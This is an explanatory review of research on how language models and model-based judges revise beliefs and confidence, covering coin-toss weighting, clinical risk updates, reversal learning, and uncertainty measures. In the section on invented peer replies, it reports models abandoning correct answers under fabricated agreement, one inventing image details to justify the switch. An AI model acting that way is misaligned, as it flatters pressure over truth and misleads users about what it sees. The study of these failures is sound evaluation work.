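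*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* applies this measure to real biological results. In one type of question, a model estimates the probability that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in a particular line of cancer cells. The researchers asked for this probability with no evidence, then with one related result, then two, and so on up to 16. They withheld the result that directly tested the claim so they could check every forecast against it.

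The open-weight model Qwen3, answering without reasoning, moved furthest. Sixteen results shifted its odds towards the truth by an average of 4.37 decibans, a factor of 2.7. Claude Opus 5 moved least, by 1.39 decibans, a factor of 1.4. Yet Qwen3 had the worst Brier score of the seven systems, 0.334, compared with 0.277 for Claude Opus 5. The Brier score measures forecasting error as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Half the claims were true, and always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

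Part of the problem was that Qwen3's probabilities were too low overall. When the researchers shifted and rescaled its log odds to fit the outcomes, its score improved to 0.232. But Qwen3 also overreacted to individual results. Among forecasts that started from similar probabilities, the researchers compared the size of each update with how often the claim turned out to be true. For every 10 decibans that Qwen3 moved (a factor of 10 in the odds), the outcomes justified only 1.3 (a factor of about 1.35).

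This figure exaggerates the overreaction somewhat, because some of Qwen3's apparent updates were only random variation in its answers. The classifier does not have this problem. The researchers built it from the same Qwen3 model by adding a scoring layer like a scalar reward model's, and trained it on the outcomes of other claims. It had the best score of all, 0.177, but it also overreacted, since the outcomes justified only 4.1 of every 10 decibans it moved. A scalar evaluator can therefore rank claims well and still give individual findings too much weight. However, this classifier learned from experimental outcomes, and a reward model trained on human preferences may behave differently.

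Training can correct the size of updates. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3 to state its probability in text, with a reward based on the Brier score. The outcomes justified 8.9 of every 10 decibans it moved, a gap within the margin of uncertainty. The model repeated its previous probability after 68 percent of the results, but many of these repeats were probably correct because most results in the drug experiments were inconclusive. A test that counted them as stubbornness would have given a poor score to the model with the best-calibrated updates.

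### The weight of a belief in observations

The biological study could assess the size of updates only on average, because nobody knows exactly how strong each result is as evidence. Li and colleagues therefore used coin tosses, whose strength as evidence is known exactly, to measure a belief's weight, meaning how many new observations it is worth.

They gave a model some old evidence about a coin, added m new tosses, and asked for a prediction. They repeated this with different shares of heads in the old and new evidence, then fitted the formula

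prediction = c + a × π + S × κ

Here π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ is the share in the new. The slope a measures how much the old evidence still affects the prediction, S measures how much the new evidence affects it, and c is a constant. The weight is

w = m × a / S

Suppose an ideal observer starts by treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely, then sees 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. The observer's predicted chance of heads on the next toss is the total number of heads plus one, divided by 82.

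| Heads in the 64 old tosses | Heads in the 16 new tosses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 21/82 = 0.256 |
| 48 | 4 | 53/82 = 0.646 |
| 48 | 12 | 61/82 = 0.744 |

Between the top two rows, π rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and the prediction rises by 0.390, so a is 0.390 / 0.5, or 0.78. Between the bottom two rows, κ also rises by 0.5 and the prediction rises by 0.098, so S is about 0.195. The weight is 16 × 0.78 / 0.195 = 64, which is the number of old tosses.

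A language model's weight can differ from this number. When the three largest models in the study estimated the chance of heads on the next toss, a was between 0.50 and 0.65 and S was between 0.32 and 0.38. Near the middle of these ranges, with a = 0.56 and S = 0.35, the weight is about 26. A model with this weight revises its old belief too easily, because it treats 64 observations as if they were 26. A weight above 64 would mean that the model revised its belief too little.

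Some models started with an estimate of the coin's chance of heads that was hard to change. An ideal observer who considers every chance equally likely starts with an estimate worth two observations. When asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B behaved as if its starting estimate were worth 887 observations, so sixteen tosses hardly changed it. The figure was about 20 for Qwen3-8B and about 7 for Qwen3.8-27B.

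### The same tosses as a list and as a summary

Li and colleagues presented the old evidence either as a record listing the tosses in order or as a summary giving only the numbers of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two identically. The researchers also asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses and how likely the next toss was to be heads, two questions with the same correct answer.

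Across nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 observations counted as 20 to 53 when presented as a record and as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The table gives the weights for five of the models.

| Model | Record, next hundred tosses | Summary, next hundred tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
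| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Most of these weights are below 64, so the models were usually too quick to change their estimates. The exceptions are in three of the models, whose estimates were hard to move when the same evidence was given as a summary. The weights were no closer to 64 in larger models than in smaller ones. In the two largest models, the weight of a summary changed by a factor of about three depending on the question, but in opposite directions.

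An average weight can also combine answers that ignore the new evidence with answers that respond to it. When Qwen3-235B had a summary and new tosses and was asked about the next hundred, it repeated the old share of heads unchanged in 74 percent of its answers. Most of the other answers used the new tosses in some way. Its weight of 100 reflects both kinds of answer, and a developer would need several answers from the same prompt to notice this.

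Estimates that started almost equal could also move by different amounts on the same new evidence. In the six smaller models, Li and colleagues paired records and summaries that had led to almost the same estimate of the next toss, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Only in Qwen3-32B did both move by about the same amount.

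The layout of the new evidence mattered too. The researchers measured how much sixteen new tosses, added after a record of 64, changed the probability that a model gave to heads as the next word. This response, S, is about 0.20 for an ideal observer. Both models overweighted the new tosses when these were on their own line, with S at 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.71 in Qwen3-8B. When the new tosses continued the line of old ones, S fell to 0.00 and 0.08, so the models almost ignored them.

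The question asked made the most difference to how much weight the models gave to statements from a source. When a source reported the chance of heads, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise that figure at all in answers about the next hundred tosses, but in answers about the next toss it treated the report as worth 54 observations. Qwen3-8B treated a report as worth 288 observations under one question and 10 under the other. A judge may similarly keep a reported pass rate when asked for a score but drop it when asked whether the next answer will pass, although Li and colleagues did not test judging.

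### An answer without its evidence

Li and colleagues propose that models hold an answer without the evidence behind it. They suggest that a model recomputes its prediction from the input text each time it answers, and that the belief has only the weight the model recovers from that text. This would explain why layout and wording matter so much. For example, a model answering directly from a summary of coin tosses can use the share of heads and ignore the number of tosses.

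They tested this by hiding the first 48 tosses of a record from Llama-3.1-8B after it had processed all 64. The model had therefore computed its internal representation of the last 16 while the first 48 were still visible. Hiding them reduced the weight of the record from 14.4 observations to 4.2, and its effect on the current prediction fell by a similar proportion. The change should have been small if the representation of the last 16 tosses had stored the weight of the whole record, so the model evidently still needed access to the early tosses.

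Li and colleagues ran another test using steering, which adds numbers to a model's internal activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. They measured the average difference in activations between records with 75 and 25 percent heads, then added it once at the end of a record of sixteen tosses. In two models, this gave roughly the prediction a real record would have produced. In a third, Qwen3.8-27B, it did so when applied to the last sixteen positions but not when applied to only four. They then appended either sixteen new tosses or a passage of the same length about a town library. The table shows how much of the old influence on the prediction remained.

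| Model | Steered, after new tosses | Real record, after new tosses | Steered, after the library passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | At most 12% | 42% | All of it |
| Qwen3-8B | 7–24% | 43% | All of it |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34–61% | 29% | About 60% |

In the two smaller models, the steered prediction survived irrelevant text but not contrary evidence. This fits the account, because no earlier tosses supported the steered answer. A developer who steered a judge and checked only its current verdicts could wrongly conclude that the correction would last.

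Qwen3.8-27B fits less well, since it kept the steered prediction at least as well as a real one. Three quarters of its layers carry forward a running internal state instead of looking back at earlier text, which might preserve the change. But it was the only model of this design that the researchers steered, and it also differs from the others in size and training. The researchers also tried to give a short record the weight of a long one directly, but failed. Adding the difference between a record of 64 tosses and one of 8 left the short record worth about 3 observations in Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 21 for the real long record.

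Reasoning before answering almost removed the problem in the three open-weight models that the researchers tested this way. For these models, 64 observations were then worth 58 to 67, whether they came as a record or a summary. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and computed the answer from the total. They relied on the written count even when it was wrong. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount by Qwen3.8-27B would change the answer, its answer matched the miscount. A typical answer based on a record of 64 observations also used 1,926 to 11,149 tokens, depending on the model, which was more than twice as many as an answer based on a summary.

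Some newer proprietary models did well with little or no visible reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning the researchers could not switch off, gave them the weight of 66. GPT-6 Sol gave them the weight of 67 to 72 when they were presented as records, but only 39 to 49 when they were summarized. The researchers could see only the replies, so they could not tell whether these models carry the evidence internally or count it before answering. The results show that the large errors in open-weight models are not inevitable.

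In practice, a frozen judge should write out how much evidence supports each side so that a program can check the numbers. This would help most with findings that can be counted, such as passed and failed tests. It would not help with a scalar reward model, which produces no text. The account also doesn't explain how firmly fixed a reward model's learned preferences are, because the training labels behind them are no longer in its input.

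### Worsening and improving patients

Most evidence in real evaluations cannot be counted like coin tosses. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested updating with hospital records from 2,000 intensive-care patients. A model estimated each patient's risk of needing invasive ventilation within 24 hours, then estimated it again as new measurements arrived.

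In a controlled test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers kept the earlier records and the model's previous estimate fixed, then added breathing measurements altered to show the patient getting worse or better. The changes were subtle, moderate or strong, and the test covered 4,545 cases.

| Strength of the change | Rise in risk when worsening | Fall in risk when improving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
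| Subtle | 16.43 points | 11.66 points | 4.78 points |
| Moderate | 30.86 points | 18.72 points | 12.14 points |
| Strong | 45.21 points | 25.55 points | 19.65 points |

The model's estimate usually moved in the right direction, and it moved further when the change in evidence was stronger. Repeated information moved the estimate by only 0.74 points on average, and neutral information did not move it at all. But at every strength, worsening evidence moved the estimate further than improving evidence did, and the difference grew from 4.78 to 19.65 points.

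An ideal reasoner can produce a similar difference, so this does not by itself show a bias. Suppose the risk is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Evidence pointing to a higher risk, with a likelihood ratio of 4, raises it by 30 points to 50 percent. Equally strong evidence pointing to a lower risk reduces it by 14 points to 6 percent.

Zeng and Zhang corrected for how far each judgement could move by dividing each rise by the largest possible rise and each fall by the largest possible fall. For subtle evidence, this slightly reversed the asymmetry, so that improving evidence had the larger effect. For moderate and strong evidence, worsening evidence still had the larger effect, by 6 and 16 percent of the largest possible change respectively.

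Even this correction does not match the odds rule. At a risk of 20 percent, an ideal reasoner's estimate rises by 30 of the 80 available points (38 percent) after worsening evidence, but falls by 14 of 20 (71 percent) after equally strong improving evidence. The corrected measure should therefore make improving evidence look stronger at low risks. Yet in the group of patients with the lowest previous estimates, strong worsening evidence had a much larger effect, by 32 percent of the available room, which is good evidence that the model treated worsening as the stronger signal for those patients. At high risks, the measure makes worsening evidence look stronger, so the smaller asymmetries there are less convincing.

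The model could also have been right to treat worsening as stronger evidence. A large drop in blood oxygen may tell a doctor more about the need for ventilation than an equally large rise. The researchers matched the changes by size, and nobody knows whether they also matched in likelihood ratio. They caution that the altered measurements do not represent natural courses of illness. A developer who found this pattern in a judge couldn't assume it was a mistake, because a failed test may be stronger evidence than a passed one.

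In another test, the researchers held the current measurements fixed and changed only the previous estimate shown to the model. Raising it from 10 to 90 percent raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. The effect was 24 points when the model instead predicted whether patients would need drugs to support their blood pressure. The researchers had assigned the previous estimates themselves, so these carried no information about a patient's history, as a real earlier estimate might.

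In ordinary use, seeing their own previous estimates increased the average error of all eight models that the researchers tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Compared with an estimate made from the current measurements alone, Qwen3-8B's new estimate was further from the outcome in 46 percent of cases and closer in 30 percent. Telling Qwen3-8B that its earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated reduced the pull of that estimate by 1.3 points but slightly increased the average error.

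A stricter remedy kept the estimate made with the earlier judgement only if that estimate had moved in the same direction as the patient's breathing measurements. When the rule also required fairly strong measurements, harmful changes fell from 60 to 47 percent of the changes that affected accuracy. But the rule accepted so few changes that it used the model's history in only 5.6 percent of cases.

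Qwen3-8B responded to evidence but was still a poor forecaster. Given a patient who would need ventilation within a day and one who would not, it gave the first a higher risk about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

### Choices after the rewards switch

The standard an evaluator should apply can change. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models notice when a previously good choice becomes a bad one. The models chose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 coins each time. In some phases, a choice of one planet had an 80 percent chance of winning and the other had a 20 percent chance. In other phases, these chances were reversed, or both were 50 percent. The prompt included the full history of choices and results, along with a warning that the better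 planet could change several times.

A new phase began once the model had chosen the target planet in seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 choices at most. The table gives results for phases that followed a fixed order, along with people's results on a similar task for reference.

| Player | Switched after a loss | Choices before leaving the old favourite | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
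| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 19.6 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 7.2 | 126 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 7.3 | 120 |
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

Staying after a single loss is often correct. Suppose a player gives odds of 9 to 1 that the old favourite is still the better planet. A loss is four times as likely if the other planet is now better, so one loss should lower the odds to 2.25 to 1 and a second to 0.56 to 1. The player should therefore stay after one loss and switch after two in a row. People may have switched too readily.

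The models' delays are harder to justify. After a switch, the old favourite loses 80 percent of the time, so seven choices usually bring five or six losses. DeepSeek's average delay of 19.6 choices was longer than any phase could last, so it must have stayed with the wrong planet throughout some phases.

Total wins are a poor measure of how quickly a player adapts. Choosing at random would win about 125 times, because the two planets' chances of a win average 50 percent in every phase. GPT-5.2 adapted much faster than DeepSeek but still won fewer times than random choice would, partly because the game moved to a new phase soon after a player found the better planet.

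When the phases came in random order, all three models took longer to leave the old favourite, but they also won more. Wang and colleagues interpret this as rigid behaviour alongside better performance. Part of the contrast may come from their measure. In a quarter of the random-order phases that have a better planet, it is the same planet that was better before an intervening phase in which the two were equal. The published definition counts staying with the old favourite in these phases as failing to adapt, even though it is the right choice.

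Similar behaviour can have different causes. Wang and colleagues fitted the choices with a learning model in which each result moves a planet's estimated value part of the way towards 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A separate parameter sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. For DeepSeek, a win moved the value 42 percent of the way and a loss less than 3 percent. For Gemini, wins and losses both moved the value about 25 percent of the way, but small differences in value strongly affected its choices.

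Suppose a model's fitted value is 0.50 for one planet and 0 for the other. After a loss on the first planet, Gemini's value for it falls to 0.11, and the chance that Gemini chooses it again falls from 98 to 69 percent. DeepSeek's value falls only to 0.46, and its chance of choosing the planet again falls from 84 to 82 percent. Both models will usually choose the same planet again, but only Gemini's value has fallen substantially. The fitted values describe behaviour and need not correspond to anything inside the models.

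### Finding an evaluator's own figure

Researchers could adapt the coin experiment to a reward model by controlling its initial preference. They could invent two styles of answer, A and B, choosing styles so that the base model does not favor either. They would train several copies of the reward model on 1,000 comparisons, with A winning 25 percent of the time for some copies and 75 percent for others. Each copy would then receive 500 new comparisons in which A won either 25 or 75 percent of the time. The researchers would use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each copy's scores on unseen pairs into probabilities, then estimate a and S with the same regression.

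If a were 0.6 and S were 0.2, the weight would be 500 × 0.6 / 0.2, or 1,500. The reward model's first 1,000 labels would then count as much as 1,500. Some copies should instead receive 500 comparisons about something unrelated. Like the library passage, these would serve as a control, showing how much of the old preference further training erases by itself.

The figure would depend on how developers retrain the model. If they train only on the new labels until the predictions match them, the old labels stop having any influence and the weight is zero. If they pool all 1,500 labels and train until the predictions match the combined share, a is two thirds, S is one third and the weight is exactly 1,000. Real training usually stops somewhere between these two cases. An estimate such as the roughly 100,000 comparisons needed to close the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models therefore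 depends on the training procedure as well as on the preference being changed.

Li and colleagues suggest a related test. Researchers would fine-tune two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability. They would then give both models contrary evidence and compare how much their predictions change. With reward models, this test could show whether a preference learned from many comparisons is harder to change than the same preference learned from a few examples with precise target scores.

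A frozen judge needs a different test, because its evidence arrives in its prompt. Researchers could use program checks with known error rates, such as independent tests that each fail 10 percent of correct programs and 40 percent of incorrect ones. Each failure is then about 6 decibans of evidence against the program. They would ask for the judge's probability that the program is correct in fresh prompts with zero, one, two or more failures, and repeat this for programs about which it was initially doubtful, fairly confident or nearly certain. They would also present the same failures as a list and as a count, and ask for both a verdict and a probability. They would then calculate how many decibans the judge moved per failure and compare that with 6.

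## Whether confidence or entropy predicts revision

If a judge's least certain verdicts are the first to change, recording its uncertainty once, before any counter-evidence arrives, could replace the many prompts needed to measure how far it moves after each failed test. But researchers developed most measures of uncertainty to predict whether an answer is right, not how easily it can be overturned, and a wrong answer can be harder to overturn than a right one.

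### What the measures observe

Predictive entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible answers. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

A judge that gives "correct" a 50 percent chance has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.72 bits at 80 percent and 0.29 bits at 95 percent.

The answer margin is the log probability of the model's preferred answer minus that of its closest rival. With only two possible verdicts, the margin is the log odds. The entropy of a two-way verdict determines the size of the margin, so recording both adds no information. The same is true of a scalar reward model that compares two answers, because the difference between its scores is the margin.

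Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is, and it may not match the model's probabilities. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that models from four families stated higher confidence in plausible fabrications than in correct answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, choosing the one with higher stated confidence would have been right only 28 to 36 percent of the time. Choosing with a measure based on the entropy of each word the models wrote would have been right 76 percent of the time.

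Other measures require several answers to the same question. In van Buuren (2026), *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, a model answers each question ten times, and the frequencies of its answers serve as probabilities. If one answer comes up five times, its share is 50 percent whatever the other five are, but the entropy is 1 bit if those five are identical and 2.16 bits if they are all different. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before counting them, so five replies of "Rome" and five of "the city of Rome" give an entropy of zero instead of 1 bit.

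Finally, disagreement within an ensemble compares several models, such as a panel of judges or several reward models trained separately.

| Measure | What it observes | Can a scalar reward model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy or margin of a verdict | The present balance between answers | Yes, from the difference between two scores |
| Stated confidence | What the model writes about its certainty | No |
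| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning of repeated answers varies | No |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much separate models differ | Yes, with several models |

### Two sources of one bit

Two predictions with the same entropy can differ in how much new evidence changes them. The two coin observers from earlier, one who has seen two tosses and one who has seen forty, both give heads a probability of 0.5, so each prediction has 1 bit of entropy. Yet the same ten tails move the first observer's probability more than three times as far as the second's.

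The difference comes from how much of the bit is uncertainty that evidence can reduce. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, which land heads 25 and 75 percent of the time. Someone who draws a coin without knowing its kind should predict heads with probability 0.5. If they then learned its kind, the next toss would still have 0.81 bits of entropy, which is outcome noise. The other 0.19 bits are uncertainty about the coin's kind, which tosses can reduce. If the bag held only fair coins, the whole bit would be noise, and no run of tails should change the prediction.

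In general,

predictive entropy = expected outcome noise + uncertainty about the coin

Observers who start with every chance of heads equally likely, and then see as many heads as tails in n tosses, can calculate the noise exactly. With a = n/2 + 1, it is

[1/(a + 1) + 1/(a + 2) + … + 1/(2a)] / ln 2

After two tosses, a is 2 and the noise is (1/3 + 1/4) / 0.693, or 0.842 bits. After forty tosses, a is 21 and the sum runs from 1/22 to 1/42.

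| Tosses seen | Predictive entropy | Outcome noise | Uncertainty about the coin | Prediction after one more head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.842 | 0.158 | 0.600 |
| 40 | 1 bit | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.512 |

Uncertainty about the coin equals the average information the next toss gives about it. This is why that uncertainty, unlike total uncertainty, is related to the size of the next revision.

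A single reading of a judge's output probabilities cannot show this difference. Both observers give 0.5, so any calculation on that number gives the same result for both. Repeating the question doesn't help, because both would answer "heads" about half the time, so sampled and semantic entropy cannot show the difference either.

Asking the observers for the chance that the next two tosses both land heads would separate them. The one who has seen two tosses should answer 30 percent (0.5 × 0.6), and the one who has seen forty should answer 25.6 percent (0.5 × 0.512). But this is already a test of revision, because the answers differ only in how much each observer's prediction would change after a head.

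An ensemble can estimate the split if its members have learned different things. Researchers measure the members' disagreement by subtracting the average of their individual entropies from the entropy of their average prediction.

| Probabilities from four judges that an answer is right | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
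| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

Even an exact split would describe only how an ideal observer should revise. Li and colleagues found that a language model's estimates that started almost equal could move by different amounts, depending on how the old evidence was laid out.

### When low confidence should predict a reversal

Confidence should still be useful for some judgements. Unlike the coin observers, a judge deciding whether a particular answer is right is not estimating a rate. If the strength of the counter-evidence is fixed, the judge's current odds are enough to determine, under the odds rule, whether the verdict should change. A finding that is four times as likely if the answer is wrong than if it is right should reverse every "right" verdict held with less than 80 percent confidence, and none held with more.

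However, the finding should move all of these judgements by the same amount in log odds, 1.39. Low confidence should therefore predict which verdicts reverse, but not which beliefs move furthest. This arithmetic alone could produce more reversals at low confidence, so a study that finds them may not have shown that the model has any information about how firm its beliefs are.

### Confidence when a document contradicts the model

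The best evidence for a link comes from *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which tested eight language models on 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. In the main condition, the conversation showed the model's own answer, followed by a user citing a source that gave a false one. The model reasoned, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a final answer. Other prompts told the model to answer only from the document or to rely on its own knowledge.

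Six of the eight models were more likely to follow the false document when they were less confident. The correlations were weak, from −0.16 to −0.23, so confidence accounted for at most about 5 percent of the variation. Among obscure questions, confidence predicted the model's choice, but how well known the subject was did not. In the main condition, the odds of following the document were about 38 percent lower for each extra point of confidence.

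However, these ratings came too late to be forecasts. The model had already read the document and written its reasoning, so it may have settled on its answer by then. A low rating could reflect a decision to give way that the model had already made.

Another comparison in the study bears more closely on which answers can change. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same obscure question, depending on whether the instruction presented the document as a source the user had found or told the model to rely on its own knowledge. Average confidence was 3.28 in these cases and 3.52 where the answer stayed the same, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.074). In one of the 71 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted a document that called the astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician, but rejected the claim under the other instruction. It gave the same facts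 about him and rated its confidence 4 both times.

Instructions also affected the relation between confidence and choice. Across all prompts, the two versions of Claude showed almost no correlation (−0.02 and 0.01). Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the relation reversing when the prompt told Claude to rely on its own knowledge, because Claude then often followed the document with high confidence. But the study also found a correlation of −0.59 for Claude on obscure questions under that instruction and the main one combined, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

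The document-only prompt may be a better explanation. Under that prompt, models followed the document about 98 percent of the time, and their rating meant confidence in the document rather than in their own knowledge. GPT-4o's correlation was much stronger without that prompt and the famous questions (−0.73) than with them (−0.23). Whichever explanation is right, a rating of 4 did not mean the same thing under every instruction, so a developer cannot assume that a cut-off chosen for one prompt will work for another.

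Kumaran and colleagues also found a confidence threshold for changing an answer. Their experiment suggests that such a threshold can move. Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice far more often when its first answer was hidden, and hiding that answer could not have altered the model's confidence at the time it answered.

### Answers that change while stated confidence does not

Stated confidence can also stay almost constant while a model reverses its answers. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten vision-language models about computer-generated scenes such as stacks of blocks and route puzzles. Each model gave an answer, a justification and a confidence from 0 to 1. It then saw replies from other models, three identical invented replies, or only a request for its final answer. The invented replies always contradicted the model's answer, and were correct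 whenever that answer was wrong.

The table covers the invented replies and the eight models that nearly always stated their confidence. The confidence figures are averages over right and wrong first answers.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 62% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
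| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Inkling | 42% | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.6 | 17% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 0.75 | 0.74 |

These models also corrected 77 to 97 percent of their wrong answers, so most of them changed their answers often. Yet average confidence never moved more than 0.08 across all ten models and three conditions.

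A model's confidence rating can stay almost the same when its beliefs have changed greatly, because the second rating may apply to a different answer. If a model is 92 percent confident in A and later 95 percent confident in B, its odds on A have fallen from 11.5:1 to at most 1:19, a factor of more than 200. Someone who compared only the two ratings would think the model had become slightly more certain.

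This experiment does not settle whether the first confidence rating could have predicted the change, because Jawaid and colleagues compared averages and did not test whether the answers that changed had started with lower confidence. Claude Opus 5 was less confident than GPT-5.6 Luna but gave up far fewer right answers, which suggests that ratings from different models cannot be compared directly.

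In one comparison, two models saw the same invented replies, and both reported a confidence of 0.99 before and after. One kept its correct answer, while the other abandoned it and justified the new answer by describing three holes that were not in the image. If three independent reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time, their replies have a combined likelihood ratio of about 13, which should reduce odds of 99 to 1 only to about 8 to 1 and leave the original answer in place. Either 0.99 did not represent the second model's real odds, or the model gave the replies far too much weight.

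### The same health evidence in two orders

A model's output probabilities don't depend on its self-reports, but they can be just as misleading about revision. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested six open-weight language models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. They calculated confidence, entropy and margin from the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no".

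| Pages in the prompt | Average accuracy | How often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 67% |
| Correct page | 92% | 81% |
| Incorrect page | 43% | 48% |
| Both, correct page first | 83% | 75% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71% | 65% |

When both pages were present, reversing their order changed 11 to 25 percent of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, although the difference for Qwen3.5-9B could be due to chance.

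On one question, whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave odds of about 12,600 to 1 for "yes" when the correct page came first. When the same pages were reversed, it gave odds of about 1.2 million to 1 for "no". Its entropy was almost zero in both cases, so low entropy did not mean that the judgement would hold when the pages were swapped.

Entropy also did not reliably indicate that the pages conflicted. Adding an incorrect page to a correct one raised average entropy in all six models, whichever page came first. But adding a correct page before an incorrect one made four of the six more certain. Han and colleagues conclude that uncertainty often depends on which document dominates the answer rather than on the contradiction itself.

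A model can be right to become more certain after conflicting evidence is added. Suppose it starts at odds of 9 to 1 for the right answer. An incorrect page with a likelihood ratio of 9 against that answer makes the odds even and raises the entropy to 1 bit. A correct page of equal strength then restores the odds to 9 to 1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Entropy measures how evenly the evidence balances, so it can fall when a conflict appears. The effect of page order is harder to defend, because the evidence is the same in either order.

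Han and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect confident mistakes using the model's confidence, entropy and margin, along with numerical representations of the question and pages. When the model was given only an incorrect page, the classifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for confidence alone. A version trained to detect drops in confidence instead of mistakes scored 46 percent.

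A similar classifier might predict which verdicts a judge will reverse when challenged. But to train it, a developer would first have to challenge the judge on a set of verdicts and record which ones it reversed.

### Entropy when information is missing

Entropy sometimes shows that a model lacks information better than confidence does. In van Buuren's experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered 400 questions about short passages, with different amounts of each passage removed. As the passages got shorter, accuracy fell and the entropy of the ten sampled answers rose. Confidence, defined as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, fell much more slowly. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 5 percent without the passage, but confidence was still 52 percent.

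Those 148 questions make the advantage of entropy look larger than it is, because van Buuren selected them partly for having high entropy without the passage and almost none with it. Across the full set, entropy explained up to 5.7 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy than confidence did. This is evidence that entropy predicts accuracy slightly better, but van Buuren did not test whether it predicts revision.

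Some of the same data does bear on revision. Without the passage, the model gave the same wrong answer every time to 41 of the 400 questions. For example, when asked what "AFC" stood for, it named the Asian football body. Given the passage, which was about the Super Bowl, it always answered "American Football Conference". Entropy on these questions was close to zero without the passage, yet adding the passage changed the answer completely.

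Another 54 questions had almost no entropy without the passage, but the model answered them correctly both times. The passage agreed with these answers, so the model had no reason to change them and they are not examples of resistance. Van Buuren defined both groups by what happened once the passage was present, so their sizes do not show how likely a low-entropy answer is to change. The 41 cases do show that a model can easily revise a low-entropy answer.

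Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of entropy. A model that gives one answer 93 percent of the time will give it ten times out of ten in almost half of all trials, and its measured entropy will then be zero.

### Mistakes that a whole panel shares

A panel of judges can expose uncertainty that a single judgement would miss, but only where the judges differ. If they have all learned the same wrong prior, they will disagree as little as if they were all right. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found this in language models acting as judges and traced the effects in models that learned from those judges.

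The researchers trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing reference answers. At the default threshold, the main judge accepted so many wrong answers that the trained models did not learn to abstain. The researchers therefore also tested stricter thresholds, including one at which each judge accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. At that threshold, one judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, even though it gave that answer a 96 percent chance of being correct.

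At this strict threshold, the judges accepted 54 to 92 percent of right answers about the capitals of present-day states, but only 13 to 45 percent of those about former states. Their mistakes also overlapped. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. Strictness alone would cause some of this overlap. If each judge rejected 60 percent of right answers at random, at least two of the others would also reject the same answer 65 percent of the time.

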